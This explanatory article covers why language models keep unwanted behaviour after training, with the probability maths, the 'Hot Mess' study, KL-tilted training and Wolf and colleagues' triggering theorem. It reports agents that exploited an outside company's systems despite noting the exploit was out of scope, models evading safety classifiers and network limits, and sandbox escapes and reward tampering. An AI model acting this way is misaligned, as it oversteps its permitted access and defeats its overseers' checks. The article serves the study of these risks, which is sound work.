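# Unpredictable behaviour that remains after AI training, and how its risk can be bounded

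## How trained models come to behave in ways nobody specified

Residual behaviour is unwanted behaviour that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can still produce after training. These models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and "agents" that write software or operate a computer for someone. Developers train them at length to avoid lying, giving dangerous instructions or acting without permission, and newer models usually do better on the developers' tests than older ones. But developers cannot show that training removes the behaviour entirely. Some of it appears only in use, in situations that nobody thought to test.

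### Fitting a model to examples

A language model is a large mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by an automatic procedure. It has no list of rules like those a programmer would write to make ordinary software refuse a request. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that "you're sort of growing it". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed", and that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

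The procedure starts with text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens and the training text at between 1 and 20 trillion. At each position in the text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss, which is small if the model gave that token a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, write the loss over a passage of T tokens as an average:

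L = −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

Here wₜ₊₁ is the true next token, and p is the probability the model gave it based on all the preceding tokens. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this with each new batch of text.

The training loss is an average over a finite set of examples. It can fall while the model still does very badly on a few of them, because a few cases among trillions barely change the average. The loss does not directly constrain the model on inputs unlike any of the examples, where its behaviour is whatever the weights produce. The loss also has no term for things the model must never write. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) works through the derivative of this loss and notes that wrong tokens lose probability only implicitly,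 because all the probabilities must add up to one.

A low average loss also doesn't show which pattern the model has learned. *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a medical model trained on chest X-rays that learned to rely on each hospital's watermark instead of the patient's anatomy. The watermark predicted the correct answer well enough in the training images to keep the loss low.

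### Training on judgments

After this first stage, a model can continue almost any text, including hate speech. Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses, using the same loss as before. In preference alignment, they give it pairs of possible continuations, one accepted by a judge and one rejected, and train it to make the accepted kind more probable. The judges in the textbook are usually people. Pachocki describes a related method in which another AI usually checks the model's actions against a written specification or "constitution" and rewards the ones that fit.

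All of this training changes how likely a model is to give particular answers. CSET explains that when a person marks a hateful answer as bad, the update makes the model less likely to generate hate speech in future. Much of the later training also works on answers that the model produces by random draws, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes as the most basic form of exploration. An answer that comes up once in ten million draws may never reach a judge who could mark it down. Pachocki says that rewarding good conduct can be "very effective in the average case" but also brittle, because it depends on what the training covered and on how the model extends that to new situations.

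OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an unplanned habit to a reward used in training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the models began putting small creatures into their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit was concentrated among users who had picked a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which is nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. OpenAI had designed the reward to encourage the Nerdy style, but in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, it tended to score answers containing a goblin or gremlin above answers to the same problem without one.

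The reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which answers containing the tic went back into later training data and made it more common. The company withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, which it says made goblins "less likely" to appear where they did not belong. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so in its coding tool OpenAI had to rely on a written instruction against mentioning the creatures. Goblins are harmless, but a reward can favour a worse habit in the same way.

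### How a model produces an answer

Once training ends the weights stay fixed, and yet the same question can bring different answers. For each possible next token the network computes a score, or logit. A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the user or operator chooses. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 draws, each depending on the ones before, so one unlikely token near the start can change the rest of the answer.

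Jurafsky and Martin illustrate temperature with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, whose scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Put through the formula, those scores give:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00002 | 0.00000004 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

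A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely output, and a high one spreads it out. The two smallest probabilities are above zero, though the textbook rounds them to zero. The exponential of any finite number is positive, and the proofs about whether training can remove a behaviour start from that fact.

An operator could remove chance by always taking the highest-scoring token. Jurafsky and Martin report that in practice people do not do this, because the text comes out generic and repetitive. It also would not prevent bad behaviour, because if the highest-scoring tokens after some input form a harmful answer, the model will give that answer every time. Plain random sampling makes sentences weird, because the vocabulary holds so many odd tokens that together they come up often, although each is very improbable. Operators therefore lower the temperature or cut off the least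 likely tokens. This deals with weird sentences fairly well but does less about a harmful answer made up entirely of ordinary words.

### From words to actions

A strange sentence in a chat does little until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent's output can take effect with less delay or none. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model outputs either a final reply or a tool call. The program runs any tool call, appends the result to the text and queries the model again, until the model produces a final reply. One request may lead to hundreds of tool calls, which can change files on the user's machine.

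An unlikely token can thus lead an agent to delete a folder. The token also stays in the text the model reads at every later step, so later steps may build on it. But not every agent failure comes from an unlikely token. Axios reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark targeted the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the exploit was "outside intended scope", then that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same, and concluded that they should continue. Pachocki says the agents did keep to a boundary against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other things their training had taught them, which fits his worry about coverage.

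### Rates and volumes

The usual measure of residual behaviour is a failure rate, the share of uses, drawn from a stated mix of inputs, in which the unwanted behaviour occurs. The rate depends on that mix. For example, ChatGPT mentioned goblins far more often with users of its Nerdy personality than with everyone else. A rate that testers measure on their own questions may therefore not hold for the public's questions.

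If the rate is p and the number of uses is n, the expected number of failures is p × n. A failure in one use out of a million sounds negligible, and over a billion uses it comes to 1,000 failures. The chance of at least one failure, if the uses are independent, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

since (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n uses go well. With p at one in a million, the chance is 9.5% after 100,000 uses, 63% after a million and 95% after three million. By a billion it is a certainty for every practical purpose. A developer who cuts the failure rate tenfold while use grows tenfold has the same number of failures as before.

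The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is often a poor assumption. If a failure depends on a particular kind of request, failures will cluster when that kind of request becomes popular. The expected total is still 1,000 in a billion, but a long stretch without failures is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than the formula suggests. The steps in an agent's loop are also rarely independent, since each builds on the last. If they were independent, a step that goes wrong one time in 10,000 would spoil about 2% of tasks that take 200 steps.

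Published rates of unwanted behaviour in current models are low, but they can still mean many events when a model is used heavily. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to reach a service illegitimately. All of these were in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one output of the model). Anthropic later gave the same ceiling for unwanted actions in a document that covers Claude Mythos 5.1. At a ceiling of one in 10,000, there could be up to 100 such events in a million completions and 100,000 in a billion. The true rate may be well below the ceiling, but the figure counts only what the monitors detected.

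A bare count of incidents can mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers a review of more than 141,000 items from Anthropic's cybersecurity testing, which identified three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The resulting rate, about one in 47,000, is a poor measure of how often the models fail, because the incidents could happen only in a testing environment that a misunderstanding had left connected to the internet, and most of the items presumably came from environments without that fault. The rate could be far higher where the connection is open.

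### Removing failures and bounding them

A developer might try to remove the behaviour, so that the model cannot produce it on any input. Alternatively, the developer might accept that some failures will remain and try to bound them, by establishing an upper limit, valid under stated assumptions, on the probability or size of a harm.

When training does not remove a behaviour, it usually still suppresses it, making it less likely but not impossible. In a short test, a well-suppressed behaviour looks the same as a removed one. But saying that a behaviour has been removed is a claim about every input anyone might supply, which is much broader than saying that it occurs less often. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* makes a comparative claim, that the model is "significantly less likely" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions such as unauthorised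 transactions.

Suppressing a behaviour makes it less likely but does not establish a limit on how often it will happen or how much harm it can do. A bound on probability would be "at most one use in a million, for requests like the ones in this sample". For a bound on size, suppose a firm lets an agent spend money but has its bank refuse anything over $100 per task. If the agent fails on one task in a million, then over a billion tasks the firm should expect 1,000 bad payments and a loss of no more than $100,000. The firm can work out the most it could lose on a single task without knowing why the agent misbehaves, but it needs to be confident that the agent cannot change the bank's limit and cannot lose anything except money.

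In practice, developers work on both alignment, which means training a model to behave as intended, and monitoring. OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" against misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes attempts to remove faults from training and a test of how much those faults matter. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of one model's training after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to collect the reward without doing the task. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. For the test, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox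 (an isolated computing environment) and was willing to tamper with its own reward. None of the publicly available models tested in the same simulations misbehaved to that degree. This is decent evidence that cleaner training suppresses the behaviour, but Anthropic does not claim to have eliminated it. Some flawed environments still get through, and the company writes that its models "are not perfectly aligned".

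The other half of the work is preparing for a model to sometimes try the wrong thing. Anthropic built a classifier that monitors test runs, blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company now asks outside testers to keep cybersecurity tests off the internet by default and to check the isolation before every evaluation. Before the July incidents, it had relied largely on one safeguard in such tests, the configuration of the environment, which was wrong in those incidents.

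## What it means for a model's behaviour to be unpredictable

People call an AI model unpredictable for at least three reasons. The first is chance variation. The software draws tokens at random, so the same question can get a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. The second is systematic failure that nobody foresaw. Such a failure happens whenever the conditions for it arise, like the errors of a medical model that had learned to read hospital watermarks instead of anatomy. The third is sensitivity to small changes in input. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan".

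Chance variation is the easiest of these to manage, because the rate of errors can be predictable even when individual errors are not. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting any question wrong, independently each time. Nobody can say which of its next 10,000 answers will be wrong, but about 95% of the time the number of wrong answers will be between 940 and 1,060. An operator can plan for that, as an insurer plans for house fires. A systematic failure has a steady rate only while the questions that trigger it come up as often as before.

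An operator can remove most chance variation by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the highest-scoring token. This makes the model's behaviour repeatable but not necessarily predictable, because systematic failures remain and a slightly different input can still produce a very different answer.

### Fixed errors and random errors

Two models can each get 10% of questions wrong in different ways. A fixed-error model always fails on the same 10% of questions, while a random-error model has a 10% chance of failing on any question each time someone asks it.

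A simple remedy is to ask three times and take the majority answer. The random-error model then fails only if at least two of its three answers are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So voting cuts its error rate from 10% to 2.8%. The fixed-error model gives the same wrong answer three times and stays at 10%. (The calculation assumes that the three answers are independent and that wrong answers always agree with each other. If they spread over several options, voting does slightly better.)

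Real models fall between these extremes, since each question has its own chance of error. Voting helps on questions that the model gets right more often than not. On questions that it usually gets wrong, voting makes things worse:

| Chance that one answer is wrong | Majority of three is wrong | Majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
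| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy scores don't distinguish between models like the two imaginary ones, so they score consistency separately. They run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and compute (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail and 0 if they split evenly. The fixed-error model would score 1 and the random-error model 0.64. They applied twelve measures of reliability, including this one, to 15 real models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

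Which of the two models is safer depends on whether users know which questions the fixed-error model fails on. Users who know can take those questions elsewhere. Until then, the model fails everyone who asks one of them, and asking again to check the answer gives false reassurance.

### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians describe this difference with the terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains for machine learning researchers. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can in principle reduce it. Uncertainty about the next mistake is aleatoric for the random-error model and epistemic for the fixed-error model, because anyone who had already asked the fixed-error model the question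 would know the result.

Whether an outcome counts as random depends on what the observer knows. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which people normally treat as pure chance, although someone who knew the coin's full physical state could do better than guess. Similarly, each token sampled from a language model is random to a user, but an engineer who has the weights, the input and the starting value of the random-number generator can work out nearly the whole answer in advance.

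Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to the habit of dividing prediction error into a "reducible" and an "irreducible" part as if the division were fixed. They write mostly about social outcomes, such as the course of a person's life, but the argument is general. They break the true outcome down like this:

true outcome = current prediction + gain from a better model + gain from better data on outcomes + gain from better inputs + ε

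ε is the part of the error that is truly random. The three gains are all epistemic, and researchers may keep finding them as long as methods and data improve. Nobody can measure ε directly, so nobody can know how much of today's error would remain after every possible improvement. Yan and Rahal conclude that claims about how predictable something is should be tentative and relative to current data and technology.

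The criticism also applies to language models, although chance is the part of their behaviour that engineers understand best. Engineers add the sampling randomness themselves and can compute it from the softmax probabilities. Their ignorance about inputs that nobody has tried is much harder to quantify. Yan and Rahal's breakdown also assumes no distribution shift, meaning that the mix of cases stays the same, and this isn't guaranteed after a model is released.

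A definition of unpredictability can take the observer's knowledge into account. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's unpredictability as the smallest average forecasting error that any predictor from a stated class can achieve. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all succeed 62.5% of the time. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a forecaster who knows the route and the weather can predict them well. Two other systems' failures follow no pattern that a simple formula using those two features could capture.

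The same definition works for the fixed-error and random-error models. Suppose a forecaster estimates the probability that each answer is wrong, and her penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the result (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right). If she knows only the 10% error rate, her best forecast is 10% for every answer, which gives an average penalty of 0.09 for either model. Once she has a list of the questions the fixed-error model gets wrong, her penalty for that model falls to zero, but her average penalty for the random-error model stays at 0.09.

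Zhou and colleagues also argue that forecasters should usually predict outcomes rather than details. A passenger needs to know whether the car will arrive safely but doesn't need a forecast of every turn of the wheel. Likewise, a developer can estimate how often a chatbot will give dangerous instructions without predicting its exact words.

More testing of the same kind doesn't always reduce ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example that has two regions of input. In the first, every result is a fair coin flip. In the second, the result depends on a hidden setting, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Data from the first region carry no information about the hidden setting, so a forecaster with a billion observations from there is exactly as uncertain about the second region as one with none. A single observation from the second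 region reveals the setting. If a small share η of the tests happens to fall in the second region, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to 1/η, so when that share is one in a million, learning the setting takes roughly a million tests.

Young also shows that disagreement between separately trained networks, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, can shrink to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right in regions where they had no training data.

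In Young's example, the forecaster knows that the second region exists. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds another kind of uncertainty, called ontological uncertainty, about whether the analyst has chosen adequate variables and categories. This probably best describes many unforeseen failures. Before ChatGPT developed its goblin habit, a list of chatbot faults to test for would hardly have included goblins, and good results on the listed faults would not have revealed the habit.

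### The Hot Mess study

How much of the error of real models is consistent, and how much varies from one attempt to the next? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this in a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They wanted to know whether advanced AI will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They use a classic formula:

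error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Statisticians usually estimate the two by training a model many times over. Hägele and colleagues instead took a model that was already trained and gave it the same task many times. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

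error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means that all its errors are inconsistent. In the coding tasks, each automatic test of the model's program scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the model fails a test in a share p of the runs, the error is p, the bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). By this measure, the random-error model has a bias² of 0.01, a variance of 0.09 and an error-incoherence of 0.9, and the fixed-error model has an error-incoherence of 0. For multiple-choice questions, the study mainly uses a version of the split based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Other versions gave similar patterns.

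The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. The team did the research in summer 2025, and all of these are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The tasks were as follows:

| Task | What the model does | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | answers hard multiple-choice science questions | at least 30 per question |
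| MMLU | answers general-knowledge questions (5,700 used) | 30 per question |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs software in 500 tasks | 30 per task |
| Model-Written Evals | answers questions about its own attitudes, for example to being disconnected | 30 per question |
| Synthetic task | imitates a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a function | 4,096 starting points |

On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers came from ten sets of worked examples placed before the question, with three answers per set. The variance on these benchmarks therefore combines chance variation and sensitivity to the input. In the synthetic task, the models ran at temperature zero, so the scatter in where they ended up must have come from the different starting points, not from sampling.

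The clearest result is that all the main models had higher error-incoherence on questions they reasoned about for longer. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions. Questions that take longer are also harder, so the team then compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was about the same. But *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that on many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the options than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. This is a fair objection to the claim that long reasoning causes inconsistency, but it doesn't refute the correlation.

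The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. In the synthetic task, where the team trained its own small models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent, but these rankings are opinions and are weak evidence about how AI systems fail.

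RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, accuses the paper of selective emphasis, because coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. The study's senior author, Sohl-Dickstein, replied that this depends on how the experiments are weighed. He reads the results as showing that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, whereas the link with length is "extremely robust". The data support his claim about size, though it is more modest than the paper may suggest with its heading that larger systems are "sometimes more incoherent".

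The team also tested a method similar to majority voting, in which they collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias didn't change. The team warns that averaging is impractical for agents acting in the world, because an operator usually can't reset the situation and try again. Letting the models reason for longer, which can help them correct their own mistakes, also slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

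### The forecast of industrial accidents

In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues take the results as some evidence that future AI failures will be more like "industrial accidents" and less like the steady pursuit of goals that nobody trained into the systems. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Sohl-Dickstein defends the extrapolation by arguing that trends measured in small models have often held in much larger ones.

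Bias has to be defined relative to a target, so the team could measure it only where there was a known right answer, such as an exam key or a set of software tests. The team acknowledges in its summary that this limits what the study can establish about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. For the open-ended safety questions, it could measure only how much the answers varied. The team also assumed that its tasks had well-chosen targets. If developers reward the wrong thing, the team expects the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because capable models will get better at pursuing whatever the training rewarded.

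Error-incoherence also measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how often the model errs. Suppose an old model gets 20% of answers wrong and variance accounts for half of that error, while a new model gets 2% wrong and variance accounts for 90% of it. Error-incoherence has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the new model is much more dependable and the inconsistent part of the error has fallen from 10 percentage points to 1.8.

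A deeper problem with the measure is that rarer failures score as more incoherent, whatever happens during them. On a single pass-or-fail task with failure probability p, error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/p, or 1 − p. An agent that carried out a careful 200-step theft in one run out of 1,000 would have an error-incoherence of 0.999 on that task. A co-author replying to RobertM accepted that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that the study had not examined whether the errors within a single transcript fit together. Whether they do is arguably the more important question for residual behaviour, which is mostly rare by the time a model is released.

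Sohl-Dickstein still thinks low bias is good news, since a goal that appears in only some runs is less likely to be shared by many copies of a model. He adds that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that its developers don't want. RobertM replies that such an AI could look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein's first point is reasonable and matters for whether copies could work together, but one run can do serious damage.

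An error on a benchmark may do no harm. A wrong answer to a science question, for example, usually hurts nobody. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most failures of AI agents as benign and a few as catastrophic. The mix of bias and variance among the benign failures may not carry over to the catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, with a minor violation counting as 0.25 and a grave one as 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, the same as one that commits grave violations in 2.5% of tasks. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare disasters.

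Some incidents of 2026 are also hard to describe as accidents. The OpenAI agents that targeted Hugging Face in July stayed on their task even after one of them had written that the exploit was out of scope. This doesn't refute Hägele and colleagues, who expect models to keep pursuing badly chosen goals that their training rewarded, and a few incidents can't establish what share of failures are like this. But resampling would have been a poor safeguard in this case. The agent that called the exploit out of scope also wrote that other agents were doing the same thing, so a majority vote might well have approved it.

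## Whether training can remove a behaviour: the theory

There are several mathematical arguments that training can't bring a behaviour's probability to zero on every input, or that if it did, nobody could confirm it. They rest on different assumptions, and most prove less than they first appear to.

### Every output keeps some probability

The simplest argument that training cannot completely remove a behaviour starts from the softmax formula, which converts a model's scores into probabilities and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. A model's support, meaning the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero, therefore contains every possible sequence of tokens, including harmful ones. Training changes the scores but leaves them finite, so it cannot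 reduce any sequence's probability to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, assumes throughout that the starting model has full support.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't set a minimum probability. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1 in 100,000, the probability of the answer is 10⁻⁵⁰. At a billion answers a second, the expected wait for it is about 3 × 10³³ years, so the probability is zero for any practical purpose. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make the same concession about false statements. A model that gives every string a positive probability must sometimes produce them, but they will be rare if their total probability is small.

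An operator can also set some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero when sampling. One common method, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example at temperature 1, "all", "the" and "your" together have a probability of 0.92, so a total of 0.9 would exclude the fourth word, "that".

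A harmful answer is then impossible if it needs even one token that the sampler cuts. But the sampler cuts tokens based on their individual probabilities, not the probability of the whole answer. An answer of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.3 each has a probability of about 3 in 100 billion, yet the sampler will keep every token. Which tokens it cuts also depends on the input, because a token that is unlikely after one question may be likely after another. An operator could ban a token on all inputs. This would stop a model from using a particular symbol, but no single token is common to all lies or all unauthorised purchases.

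### Training as rescaling

The next argument concerns what training aims for. When developers train a model to earn a reward, they often add a penalty for departing from the starting model, so that it keeps its general abilities. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model p and a starting model p₀, it is

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it is large if the trained model favours answers that the starting model almost never gave. For each input x, training then tries to maximise

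average reward − b × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where b sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative to zero, subject to the condition that the probabilities add up to one. The result is that log(p/p₀) equals r/b plus a constant, where r is the reward, and so

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/b) / Z(x)

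Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, call the result a "tilted distribution". Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a positive factor, which is larger for better-rewarded answers. An answer that starts with a probability above zero never reaches zero, so the ideal result of this kind of training is to suppress a behaviour, not remove it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

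Suppose the starting model shows some unwanted behaviour in 1 answer out of 1,000. Training gives those answers a penalty of 10 and all others a reward of 0, and b is 1. The factor is then exp(−10), or about 0.000045, and the behaviour's probability falls to about 4.5 in 100 million. Over a billion uses, that still leaves about 45 cases.

| Penalty | Probability after training | Expected cases in a billion uses |
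|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 3.7 in 10,000 | 368,000 |
| 10 | 4.5 in 100 million | 45 |
| 20 | 2 in a trillion | 0.002 |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻³⁸ |

Halving b has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Only an infinite penalty would reduce the probability to zero, but a penalty of 20 makes even one case in a billion uses unlikely.

The objective has almost the same value whether the behaviour is suppressed or removed. In the example with a penalty of 10, setting the behaviour's probability to exactly zero would lower the objective by less than one ten-millionth. The optimum stays above zero because raising the probability slightly from zero reduces the KL term by more than it reduces the reward. So the formula gives little reason to think that any noticeable amount of the behaviour must survive.

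It also describes an ideal that real training doesn't reach. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several methods with the theoretical optimum on a safety task and a summarisation task. Two widely used training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, earned substantially less reward than was possible for the same KL divergence. A much simpler method, best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the optimum. In the example above, if the reward always ranks unwanted answers last, best-of-4 returns an unwanted answer only if all four answers are unwanted, which has a probability of one in a trillion.

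This assumes that the reward gives the unwanted behaviour a lower score. If it favours the behaviour by mistake, as OpenAI's reward for a nerdy style favoured goblins, the formula makes the behaviour more common. When b is 1, an extra reward of 3 makes an answer about 20 times as likely relative to the others. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the harm from a faulty reward grows as the KL penalty gets weaker. A developer who lowers b to suppress bad answers more strongly therefore also amplifies the effect of the reward's mistakes. Like the training loss, the objective covers only the training inputs, so the formula doesn't describe what the model will do on other inputs.

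The rescaling argument also depends on the penalty. *SuperHF* (2023) points out that without the penalty, the ideal model puts all its probability on a single best answer. This would remove every other behaviour, but also most of the model's usefulness. A softmax model with finite scores could approach that ideal but never reach it.

### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

A behaviour can be very rare on average and still be likely after certain inputs. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that this is unavoidable. According to their abstract, for any behaviour that a model shows with a probability above zero, there are inputs that will trigger it. The theorem itself needs stronger assumptions. It scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assumes the following:

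- The probability that the model gives to any run of sentences s is a mixture, P(s) = αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s), in which P₋ is a badly behaved component with a weight α above zero and P₊ is a well-behaved one.
- After every possible input, the average score of the bad component's next sentence is at most γ, a negative number.
- The two components stay distinguishable. On text drawn from the bad component, the KL divergence between their predictions of the next sentence averages more than β, however long the text already is.

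Under these assumptions, for any small number ε there is an input after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. The number of sentences this input needs is at most

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof applies Bayes' rule. After the model reads a text s, the odds of the bad component are its original odds, α/(1 − α), multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s). If α is one in a million, a text that is a billion times more probable under the bad component than under the good one raises the bad component's weight to 99.9%. Because the ratio grows exponentially with the length of the text, the length needed to offset a small α grows only in proportion to log(1/α). Suppressing the bad component further, from one in a million to one in a trillion, therefore only about doubles the length needed.

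The proof also covers truncated sampling, which discards unlikely outputs, because the whole distribution converges to the bad component and that component's typical outputs are no longer in the tail.

Critics of the theorem say that its conclusion depends mostly on the mixture assumption. In effect, this assumption is that the model has a hidden switch, set to good or bad, and that each sentence it reads is evidence about the setting. A model that ignores its input and writes a bad sentence one time in 1,000, independently each time, has an above-zero probability of misbehaving, but no input can raise it. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because a mixture containing a persistently bad component with a weight of 1 in 1,000 would produce ten bad sentences in a row with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, and for this model the probability is 1 in 10³⁰. A model that sometimes returns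 to good behaviour after bad text can also violate the assumption. These critics are right that the claim in the abstract is too strong, though the assumption may be roughly true of some models.

Wolf and colleagues found some evidence for the theory in Llama 2 13B chat, a model released by Meta. Nobody can extract the theory's two components from a real model, so they trained a copy of the chat model to show the unwanted behaviour and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. The chat model's predictions converged with the stand-in's in roughly the way the theory predicts. Their estimate of β, which measures how distinct the bad component is, was about five times higher for the chat model than for a version without alignment training. They conjecture that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, and so easier to trigger.

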